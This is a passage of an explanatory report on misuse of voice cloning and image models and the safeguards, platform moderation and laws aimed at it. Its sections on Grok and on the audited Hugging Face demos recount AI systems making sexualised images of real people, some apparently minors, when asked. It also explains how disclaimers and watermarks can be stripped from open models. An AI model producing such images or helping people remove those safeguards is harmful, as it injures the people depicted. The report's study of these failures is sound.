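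OpenAI was the most cautious of the companies with a working product. It built Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for ChatGPT's preset voices. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI said in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* that only a small group of partners could use the model to copy voices from 15 seconds of speech. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. This managed access was much narrower than the early testing of DALL-E 2. One partner, a hospital group, had used a school video to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, but the restrictions prevented other hospitals from doing the same.

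In August 2025 Microsoft published an open voice model, VibeVoice. Qwen3-TTS followed in January 2026, under a licence that allows almost any use. Its two main versions are files of 2.5 and 4.5 gigabytes, and anyone could try cloning free in a web browser. Willison copied his own voice that way and wrote in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced* that anybody with a graphics card and a few gigabytes of memory could now clone voices.

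Three more releases came in the autumn of 2026. According to *Cette nouvelle IA n'a besoin que de 10 secondes* (Rakt, 2026), ElevenLabs' new model needs ten seconds of speech to clone a voice. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS needs 30 seconds and a recording of the speaker's consent. In October, *Cloner une voix depuis son PC n'a jamais été aussi simple !* (Duc, 2026) described VoiceStudio, an open-source application that clones voices and dubs videos on the user's own computer without an online service.

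| Date | System | Sample | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Jemine's toolbox | 5 seconds | Open code |
| January 2023 | VALL-E (Microsoft) | 3 seconds | Paper only |
| January 2023 | ElevenLabs | Short clip | Public service, soon for paying users only |
| March 2024 | Voice Engine (OpenAI) | 15 seconds | Selected partners |
| August 2025 | VibeVoice (Microsoft) | Short clip | Open weights, partly withdrawn |
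| January 2026 | Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba) | 3 seconds | Open weights |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS (Google) | 30 seconds | Closed, with a consent check |
| September 2026 | Eleven v4 (ElevenLabs) | 10 seconds | Closed |

### VibeVoice, day by day

Microsoft released VibeVoice on 25 August 2025, according to the project's log (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). The model can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers, imitating each from a sample. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025) advised against commercial or real-world use without further testing. Weights for a larger version followed on 26 August, according to the log that a volunteer group keeps with its own copy (vibevoice-community, 2025).

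The volunteers made that copy on 4 September, ten days after the release. According to their log, Microsoft had already taken down its code page and models, and the page came back on 5 September with a statement but no code. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, the notes to another copy, dates the removal to 5 September and reports that somebody had re-uploaded the larger model the day before. Microsoft's log includes a statement dated 5 September but no date for the removal. On either account, copies were online within about a day of the withdrawal, and possibly before it.

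In the statement, Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had therefore removed the text-to-speech code. It did not describe the misuse or say how much there had been. A copy of the page in ivanrdg's *VibeVoice* has different wording under the same date, saying that Microsoft had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Nobody could have met that condition when people outside Microsoft already had the model, which may be why the sentence later disappeared.

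Microsoft had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software, so the volunteers who restored it were within their rights. They also added code for fine-tuning the model on a new voice or language, which made their version more adaptable than the one Microsoft had withdrawn. In August 2026 a version of the larger model, contributed by Bezzam, was still online at *VibeVoice-7B-hf*. Microsoft had withdrawn the larger model and the code, but its own page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered the smaller model's weights to anyone who could find the code elsewhere.

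The withdrawal may have discouraged some casual users who went to Microsoft's page and found nothing that worked. No published figures compare use before and after, so the size of that effect is unknown.

Microsoft's next voice model, released on 3 December 2025, had a stronger safeguard. It came with a fixed set of voices, and Microsoft left out the component that turns a new recording into a voice. Anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the company. Users can't switch a missing component back on, although a skilled team might build a replacement. But the safeguard did little to prevent voice cloning, because the earlier models, which do clone voices, were still easy to find online. Stability AI had the same problem when it filtered Stable Diffusion 2 and left version 1 in circulation.

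### What the disclaimer and the watermark could do

Microsoft had taken precautions when it released VibeVoice. The model card, which Jinstudio's *VibeVoice 1.5B* reproduces, describes three: a spoken disclaimer in every audio file, an inaudible watermark, and a log of requests that the company would check for patterns of abuse. The card also prohibits imitating a person without "explicit, recorded consent" and using the model for live fakes on telephone calls. The MIT licence contains no such restrictions, so Microsoft probably could not have enforced them.

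AEmotion Studio states that all three precautions are part of the weights and therefore remain in the copies. The log can't be, because a model running on a private computer does not send records to Microsoft. If a separate program adds the disclaimer and the watermark, whoever runs the model can leave that program out, as users of Stable Diffusion could with its image filter. Anyone with the recording can also edit out a spoken disclaimer.

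An inaudible watermark is useful to people who have the audio file, the right detector and some time. A newsroom could check a suspicious recording of a politician, and the police could learn which tool a suspect had used. It doesn't help a grandmother who is phoned by someone using a clone of her grandson's voice to ask for bail money. A missing watermark also doesn't prove that a recording is real, because many tools don't add one. Watermarks are more dependable on a closed service, where the owner runs the model and can mark every clip, as Google says it does.

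### The Biden robocall

The best-known political misuse of a cloned voice involved a closed service. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there got a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call and paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs and needed less than 20 minutes.

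ElevenLabs suspended the account, which the maker of an open model could not have done, but only after voters had heard the call and outside specialists had traced the audio to its service. Its software had let a customer copy the voice of the sitting president in an election year. Two months later, OpenAI proposed a remedy for such cases, a "no-go voice list" that would block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

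Regulators and prosecutors pursued those who had placed and carried the calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 charges, and he said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

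The settlement with Lingo suggests a control point for voice cloning that home-made images lack. Somebody who wants to call thousands of voters needs a telephone company, and a regulator can make telephone companies check who their customers are. Banks are a similar control point for fraud because they transfer the victim's money. However, telephone companies are less able to stop a single call to one family, which looks like any other call, and banks are less able to stop a transfer that the victim insists on making.

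### Which services check for consent

In 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports examined voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of the six failed to take basic steps to stop people cloning a voice without permission. Consumer Reports urged companies to confirm the speaker's consent by technical means, and argued that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer protection law.

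In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, and law students at the University of California, Los Angeles made that argument against Speechify, one of the six. *Speechify’s Unfair and Deceptive Practices* alleges that anyone can clone a voice on the service from a clip of five to 60 seconds. Speechify shows users a script to read for verification, but according to the complaint they don't have to read it. The complaint also alleges that one person can clone dozens of voices without the company intervening, and that these practices break the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. These are an opponent's allegations, but anyone with an account could repeat the steps the group describes.

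Google and OpenAI use better checks. According to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026), Google asks for a recording of the voice's owner giving consent, and its system compares that recording with the sample before it creates the voice. By October 2026 OpenAI was offering copies of recorded voices only to approved customers, with a limit of 20 voices per organisation. The speaker has to read out a set sentence of consent, and OpenAI rejects the request if the sample comes from a different person.

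For its most accurate clones, PatientDesk AI gives the speaker 15 minutes to read aloud a sentence picked at random from about three million. The software then compares the reading with the uploaded recordings. In a test on 13 people, it wrongly accepted 0.45% of the pairings of two different speakers, or about 11 of 2,460. Saygili and colleagues report that it rejects 0.5% of genuine readings. The test had only 84 genuine pairs, and 0.5% of 84 is less than half a pair, so the figure must be an estimate, not a count.

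The test paired ordinary speakers with each other, none of whom was trying to imitate anyone. A good artificial copy of the victim's voice would presumably score much higher. PatientDesk AI blocks its service from generating its own test sentences, but the company can't stop other tools from generating them, so open models could weaken the checks on closed ones. This kind of check still defeats the most common approach, which is to upload a clip of another person taken from social media.

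For a quick clone from a short clip, the same company only requires the user to state that the speaker has agreed. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to close it. Keeping a model closed lets its owner check consent, but it protects people only if the owner does so. ElevenLabs in January 2024 and xAI with Grok two years later both had full control of their models and still let customers imitate people who had not agreed.

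### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, though a few very large losses could account for much of that.

These figures cover every kind of fraud in which AI came up, including fake investment advertisements and chatbot-written messages as well as cloned voices. They do not show which tool the criminals used, or whether it was open or closed. Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Some will have spoken to a cloned voice without knowing it, and others will have blamed AI for a human impersonator on a bad line. The total is therefore not a count of voice cloning, or evidence for or against open release.

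The Consumer Federation of America cites a larger figure from the Federal Trade Commission: $3.5 billion in reported losses to impersonation scams in 2025, three times the 2020 level. That total includes losses to scammers who posed as a bank or government office, with or without AI. The rise is consistent with voice cloning making fraud easier, but impersonation scams were already a large business before cloning worked well.

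Abuse of voice cloning is generally harder to measure than image abuse. Researchers could count tens of thousands of adapters for generating images of real people on Civitai because users had published them. Cloning a voice leaves no such file to count, and fraudulent calls are usually not recorded.

### How long one company's restraint lasted

Three years passed between Microsoft's description of voice cloning from a three-second sample in January 2023 and the open release of Qwen3-TTS, which needs a sample of the same length. This overstates the delay, because throughout that period people could use open tools that needed longer samples or gave rougher results. In June 2024, Microsoft's researchers described VALL-E 2 as a research project that the company had no plans to open to the public, and 14 months later the company published VibeVoice.

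OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine probably did not delay public access to voice cloning, because ElevenLabs had already been selling it for more than a year when OpenAI announced the decision. The decision may still have reduced misuse, though outsiders cannot measure the effect. ChatGPT had far more users than any cloning service, and some people who would have tried voice cloning there would never have looked for another company's product.

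OpenAI tried to prepare policymakers and banks while it withheld Voice Engine. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says the company began demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023. OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions were still doing so.

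Withholding a voice-cloning model is likely to delay the spread of the capability less in future, because many more developers can now build one. PatientDesk AI trained its cloning system in roughly 210 hours on a single high-end chip, not counting the time to generate training data. Nine-tenths of that data was artificial speech from VoxCPM2, an open model that can also clone voices. The company has kept its weights private, but anyone can clone voices with VoxCPM2.

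## Model-sharing sites and payment companies, 2023 to 2026

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the companies that host the files are the next ones able to limit misuse. For image and video models, the most important hosts are Civitai and Hugging Face. Civitai is by far the most prominent source of models that specialise in sexual content, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Hugging Face serves the whole AI industry, and in July 2026 it hosted more than 2.9 million models of every kind. Each company can delete the models it hosts, although others trained most of them.

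### What the sites provide

The site's basic service is hosting files, which lets a hobbyist supply thousands of strangers without running a server.

Search, labels, rankings and sample pictures let visitors to model-sharing sites find a model for a particular purpose without knowing anyone who makes models. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, says that a simple search for adult demos on Hugging Face turned up tools for undressing people. Users had also posted comparisons of nudification services by quality and cost.

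An online demo runs the model remotely, so a visitor doesn't need a powerful computer, only a browser, a photograph and a sentence describing the change. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million of these demos, which it calls Spaces. Demos also restore some of the control that a developer loses by publishing weights, because whoever runs the demo could check each request and result, as the owner of a closed model can.

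Civitai also let users offer to pay someone else to make a model. Buyers didn't need to know how to make one, and makers could see which models people wanted.

### Civitai's rules and the payment companies

Until May 2025, Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual images of them. The rule covered what users posted on the site but could not cover what they made with a downloaded adapter at home, where most of the abuse would have taken place.

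Enforcement was uneven even on Civitai. Researchers who studied the paid requests found that the site showed a warning on 86% of the non-sexual requests for deepfakes but only 58% of the sexual ones, which its rules prohibited. People may have worded the sexual requests to avoid notice. But when Civitai showed a warning, it had presumably recognised that the request concerned a real person, and could have refused it.

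Early in May 2025 Civitai told users that pressure from payment processors was forcing it to change its content rules. Later that month it banned all models made to recreate a real person's likeness. Kamachee and colleagues mention new regulations as a second reason. The site later deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

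By then Civitai had hosted such models for two and a half years, and journalists had reported that people used them to make fake pornography. The payment companies succeeded after bad publicity had failed, probably because a site that can't take cards loses most of its income at once. The payment companies also didn't have to prove that anyone had committed a crime with a particular model.

That power has a drawback, because a payment company answers to its shareholders and has little reason to protect a use that is legal but unpopular. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone could have used them for satire. But the vast majority depicted female celebrities, so the ban probably removed far more material for abuse than for political comment.

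### The move to Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, and other users used that time to copy them. Some had started earlier in May, as soon as the company mentioned the payment processors. Hundreds of people joined a chat group to coordinate the copying, and some shared a program for moving models in batches.

In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The copies had bland names that didn't identify the people depicted, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists had built a separate index that matched each old Civitai listing to its new copy. The reporter found the copies by checking that index against a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, the Zurich researchers.

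Five thousand models is about a tenth of the 50,000 that Civitai deleted. More must survive, because other sites and private collections also hold copies. But if most of the deleted models never reappeared in public, the ban had more effect than the re-uploads suggest. Downloads before the ban were spread across tens of thousands of models, so the archivists could not have preserved most of the use by saving a few popular ones.

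Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent but, like Civitai's earlier rules, did not explicitly prohibit models of real people. An adapter with a bland name and no sample pictures therefore broke no obvious rule. Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions.

The models were still up more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Transformer also found dozens of models whose file names openly described sexual images of celebrities, which did break the rules. One was for sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. It had been on the site for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so Hugging Face evidently hosted such models before the displaced ones arrived.

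Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of the models' web addresses. By 24 July the company had removed only some of the models, and it had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the material. A brief further search found many more models from the same accounts. A Hugging Face spokesperson said its team was always working to identify such content, and asked people to report it.

Reporting works badly when a file's name hides its purpose, because most of the people who know what the file does want it. Hugging Face had better options. It could have compared the hashes of its own files (short codes computed from a file's contents) with those Wagner and Cetinic listed for each deleted model. This would have caught exact copies whatever their names, though not altered ones. Closing a handful of accounts would have been even simpler.

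The archive also depended on Hugging Face, which stored files that its index pointed to. If Hugging Face had deleted them, many of the archive's links would have stopped working until somebody found another host. Payment companies had less obvious leverage over Hugging Face than over Civitai. Hugging Face was valued at more than $4.5 billion, had investors such as Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and probably depended much less on card payments from hobbyists.

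### Did total use fall?

There seem to be no published figures on this. The most direct test would compare each deleted model's monthly downloads on Civitai before the ban with downloads of its copies on other sites afterwards. Researchers already have the list of deleted models, and Hugging Face publishes download counts, so part of this work looks feasible. The test would miss people who had saved a model before May 2025, and it would measure downloads rather than the images that cause the harm.

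The ban came within weeks of the House vote on the Take It Down Act and the closure of one of the largest sexual deepfake sites. Any of the three could have caused a rise or fall in activity that summer, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable.

Kamachee and colleagues searched both sites in January 2026 for words often associated with abusive models and found more than 26,000 results, most of them on Civitai. Many of the words are ordinary, and the researchers caution that a name containing one is not a clear sign of abuse. The search shows how much material a moderator might have to check, but the researchers have no matching count from before the ban to show whether that amount has changed.

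Surveys of victims could capture private use that websites have no record of. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake, though "experienced" may include seeing one of somebody else. Repeating the question every year would give a better idea of whether abuse was falling than any count of models. On the supply side, the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026) describes a project led by Kevin Butler on how internet forums spread the tools and knowledge.

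For now, the argument that removals reduce use depends on comparisons with other fields. Kamachee and colleagues cite research on film and music piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Determined people could still find the copies, but casual users gave up. The effect on deepfakes could be smaller, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. Or it could be larger, because many perpetrators are teenagers, who may give up sooner than committed adults.

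Newer tools have also made the banned models less necessary. Image-editing models change a photograph on request, so the user no longer needs a separate adapter for each victim. A site that bans all adapters of real people but hosts open demos of these editors still offers an easier way to make such images.

### AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face

Bouchaud and Semenzin studied that easier route in three ways in the summer of 2026. They first looked for safeguards in the demos' code. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 from each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

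The sample was nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published. Three percent of that is about 15, and most of those used the image filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022. The filter had failed on home computers, but it could work in a demo because somebody else runs the program and visitors can't switch the filter off. Hardly anyone had used it in demos, even though it was free.

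A missing filter does harm only if the model can make sexual images, so the second design tested the models behind nine leading image-editing demos. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress her, and did not try to get round any safeguards. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, writes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, although the audit did not test them.

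Nine models are too few to represent all of Hugging Face, but the researchers chose them because visitors see them first. A single request also can't show that the other two models are safe, since they might have complied if it had been worded differently.

To measure demand in the third design, the researchers put up their own image-editing demos, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

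| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where the person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
| Involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests | 39 |

About three in five requests were therefore to undress or sexualise somebody in a picture. The small share of public figures fits the shift from celebrities to private individuals that other researchers have found on forums.

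It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised their demos as sexual. People whose requests a mainstream service had refused had more reason to try an unfamiliar demo than people who wanted to remove a background, who could use any well-known tool. The error message may also have raised the share, if people who wanted sexual images reworded their requests and tried again more often than others did. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

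The researchers acknowledge that some of the people in the pictures may have been AI-generated too. They also give no error rate for the model that sorted the requests, which matters most for the judgments about age. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they could not plausibly reduce the 655 requests to a handful. All 655 arrived within a week at demos that nobody had promoted.

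TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the host, the model's publisher, the demo's developer and the company supplying the computing power may all be different. Each can expect one of the others to add the filter, and the 3% figure suggests that this happened.

### Hugging Face's reply

The researchers showed Hugging Face their findings before publication and included some of its comments. Hassan's letter, citing a report in *Wired*, says the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. The company also said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform.

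The demos do run outsiders' code in many different forms, and a single filter might not fit all of them. But Hugging Face could require a filter only in the demos that edit photographs of people, starting with the few hundred that get the most visitors.

Hugging Face could also test demos automatically. On 5 August, a week after the audit came out, AI Forensics announced a prototype on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), that checks whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). AI Forensics ran the prototype on Hugging Face's Spaces and found some that could. The page gives no error rates, so we don't know how many harmless demos the tool would flag, but the prototype shows that a small nonprofit could build such a check quickly.

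Hassan asked Hugging Face to say by 20 August whether it had ever tried filtering requests or results, how many Spaces it had removed, and what it did to protect children. In France, the high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). An EU ban on nudification tools, which the European Parliament had approved in June, was due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

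### Judging a model without making an image

Models made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are harder for sites to check. The usual way to find out what a model can do is to prompt it and look at the results. But in the United States and several other countries, trying to generate CSAM is illegal whatever the purpose, even if the attempt fails, so a site there can't lawfully test a suspicious upload this way. These laws don't prohibit the test that AI Forensics ran, which used a picture of an adult who doesn't exist.

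Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, looked for signs of abusive training in the model itself. The team came from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child abuse. They focused on low-rank adapters, which offenders exchange because the files are small. They report that Civitai suppresses CSAM in its website's image generator but relies on users and outside organisations to flag harmful uploaded models.

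Their method, called Gaussian probing, attaches the adapter to its base model and feeds in random noise with no written description. The model begins removing noise as it normally would. The program records the activity in some of the network's internal layers and never converts the result into a picture. If Δ is the adapter, ν_j is one of m samples of noise, and H_t is the internal activity at step t of T, the adapter's profile is the average

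Φ(Δ) = (1 / mT) · Σ_j Σ_t H_t(Δ, ν_j).

Averaging over many samples cancels out the random variation between them and leaves the adapter's general effect on the model. A simple classifier then learns from labeled examples to distinguish the profiles of harmful adapters from those of harmless ones.

It would be easier to examine the adapter's numbers directly. The researchers tried this on about a thousand adapters from Civitai, and at first their classifier separated sexual from non-sexual ones equally well. But it was partly relying on size. Sexual adapters tended to have a higher rank, with a median of 64 against 32 for non-sexual ones, and they made larger changes to the model. An uploader could disguise an adapter's size without altering what the adapter does.

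To test this, the researchers scaled all the changes to a standard size. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random sexual adapter above a random harmless one, where 0.5 means guessing. The direct method's score fell from 0.92 to 0.83. The score for Gaussian probing rose from 0.92 to 0.94, so Gaussian probing does seem to measure what an adapter does to the model.

For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to adapters specialised for CSAM, but not to any of the underlying images. There were 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for a larger version called SDXL and 74 for Flux. Gaussian probing identified all of them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for Flux. It also flagged a few adult adapters, some of which may have been trained on abuse material.

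A method can detect every abusive adapter in samples this small and still miss some in wider use. A method that missed 15% of abusive adapters would still catch 18 out of 18 about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). With 74 adapters, a method with a miss rate of about 4% would have a similar chance of a perfect result. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results don't show near-perfect detection in real use.

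False alarms could be a bigger problem for a large site. If users uploaded 100,000 Flux adapters and one in a thousand was specialised for CSAM, the method might catch all 100. But at a false alarm rate of 4.2%, it would also flag about 4,200 harmless ones. Only about one flagged adapter in 43 would be abusive, and moderators could not lawfully generate images to find out which. They could instead hold back flagged files, check the descriptions and the uploaders' histories, and refer the worst cases to the authorities.

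The rate for Flux may improve with more noise samples. For security and cost reasons, the researchers used only four for that model, against 512 for the others, which makes the random error in each profile about 11 times larger (√(512/4) ≈ 11.3). They decided against tuning the noise to separate the adapters better, because tuned inputs might cause a model to produce CSAM and the law might treat that as an attempt.

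The method checks only for adapters trained directly on abuse material. If a user instead combines separate adapters, or relies on a base model that has learned about children and adult sex separately, no single file would look abusive. The method also cannot determine whether an adapter of a real person is acceptable, because the weights do not record whether that person consented. A site has to ask the uploader for proof of consent or ban these adapters altogether, as Civitai did.

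## Laws, court cases and nudification services, 2019 to 2026

Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, while Hugging Face mostly decided for itself what to remove. A law can compel an unwilling company to act, but only if the authorities can find and punish it. When someone makes a fake sexual image, the authorities may be able to act against that person, the platform that carries the image, the service that generated it, the companies that keep the service running, or the developer of the underlying model. Most legislators first targeted the people who share the images and only later the tools that make them.

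### Whom each law can reach

Virginia and California passed the first American laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019. Virginia made it a crime to spread them maliciously, and California allowed victims to sue. Nearly every state now has some law on the subject, but Ding and colleagues found that the laws' definitions are inconsistent. Several states criminalise creating a sexual deepfake without making clear whether the creator is the user, the app or the developer of the model.

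President Trump signed the first federal law, the Take It Down Act, in May 2025. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey explains that the Act makes it a crime to publish a sexually explicit fake of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes harm. Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Ding and colleagues object that victims still have to find and report the images themselves, and that the Act does nothing to stop people from making more.

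British law covers more private conduct. In England and Wales, sharing a fake intimate image without consent has been a crime since January 2024, and making or requesting one has been a crime since early 2026. In December 2025, the government also announced a plan to ban nudification tools. EU Directive 2024/1385 gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to publish manipulated sexual images that are likely to cause serious harm. Like the American Act, the directive does not cover a person who makes an image and keeps it private.

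| Law | Whom it reaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia and California laws (2019) | People who spread fake sexual images | Private creation; tools |
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | Platforms; some chatbots | Other chatbots |
| UK offences (2024 and 2026) | People who share, make or request images | Tools |
| California SB 981 (2024) | Social media platforms, which must let users report images | Private creation; tools |
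| EU Directive 2024/1385 | People who publish images | Private creation; tools |
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | People who publish images; platforms | Private creation |
| Arkansas HB 1529 (2025) | Providers and developers of image generators | Those with reasonable safeguards |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Websites and apps that offer nudification | On hold since October 2026 |
| EU ban (2026) | Providers and professional users of AI systems | People using AI privately |

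None of these laws is aimed at web hosts, login providers or payment companies, although nudification services depend on them.

### The nudification business

Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that nudification services usually require only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few pictures are free.

Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 such sites by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. Indicator estimated that the business was worth more than $36 million. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies, asking them to stop serving the sellers. They also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, whose search engines led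 people to the tools, but none of the letters carried a penalty.

The services also advertise on mainstream sites. Meta sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it promoting nudification apps on Facebook and Instagram. After 10 September that year, Indicator still found at least 9,156 ads on Meta's platforms for 11 nudification tools, which brought its count for 2025 to more than 25,000. The lawsuit may have deterred that company, but others kept advertising. Meta runs its own advertising system and could have rejected the ads without going to court.

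Apple and Google have removed many apps that openly offer to undress people, but the same ability is common in apps that advertise something else. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 face-swapping apps by trying to put an AI-generated face onto an AI-generated nude body. Seventy percent had no technical safeguard against this (80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's). None of the apps described itself as a nudification app, so a store that checks only descriptions would miss them. The researchers did not try to get round any safeguards, so some of the other 30% might have failed a harder test.

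### What lawsuits and closures achieved

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites. Ding and colleagues call it the first American lawsuit aimed at the tools instead of the images people post, and report that ten of the sites have since shut down. That is a good result for a single city, but it's unclear whether fewer people used nudification services afterwards.

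The available traffic figures are not directly comparable, because each covers a different list of sites and operators often change their web addresses. The 16 sites had about 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or 33 million a month. Ten leading sites had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The ten most visited sites had more than 38 million in October 2026. The apparent fall of two-thirds and the near-quadrupling that followed may not reflect real changes in traffic. But the figures, which count visits rather than images, show no sign of a lasting decline.

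One of the largest closures happened without a court's involvement. The sexual deepfake site that shut down in May 2025 had more than 650,000 users. Its operators said that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that they had lost too much data to continue. Nobody has publicly identified the provider or explained its decision. The closure removed a library of fake videos and a forum where members taught each other to make them, but Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity then rose on three other sites. Ding and colleagues think other service providers could shut down nudification sites in the same way. But a small service that only needs to rent a server may find a new host much more easily than a large site that has lost its archive.

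In June 2026 the American government seized two web addresses under the Take It Down Act for the first time. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the sites had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of famous women, including politicians and journalists. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared their evidence with France. French police arrested a suspect in Nice on 10 June. Both addresses ended in .com, which an American company administers, so an American warrant was enough to seize them. Many other countries administer their own web addresses, and the American government would need their cooperation to seize one.

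The Act is less effective against services that make images than against sites like those two, which published them. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned 12 nudification services that they appeared to be breaking the Act because victims had no way to request removal of images. The services could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. But a service could meet the removal requirement by adding a form and removing images on request, while continuing to make nude images from new photographs.

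### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

The largest known wave of this abuse came from a closed model. Users of X, the social network, replied to photographs with requests for Grok to undress the people in them. Grok made the images and posted them publicly, often where the victim would see them. Google's and OpenAI's image tools had a similar weakness in 2025. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that updates to these tools had allowed users to strip people down to bikinis. By July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused a simple request to do so.

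Estimates of the scale vary. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate of 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. That averages about 11,400 an hour (3,000,000 / 264). The two estimates covered different periods and may have defined "sexualised" differently. Many of the images showed people in swimwear or underwear rather than fully nude, which affects which laws apply.

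On 9 January the company limited the Grok account on X to paying subscribers, but free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website, its phone app and other parts of X. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later it reported that X had introduced measures to stop the Grok account making intimate images of people.

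X announced the fix about three weeks after the wave began and ten days after Ofcom first contacted it on 5 January. Because xAI ran the model, it could have switched off image editing on the first day, so most of the delay probably came from deciding to act. Even so, nobody could have changed every copy of an open model in three weeks.

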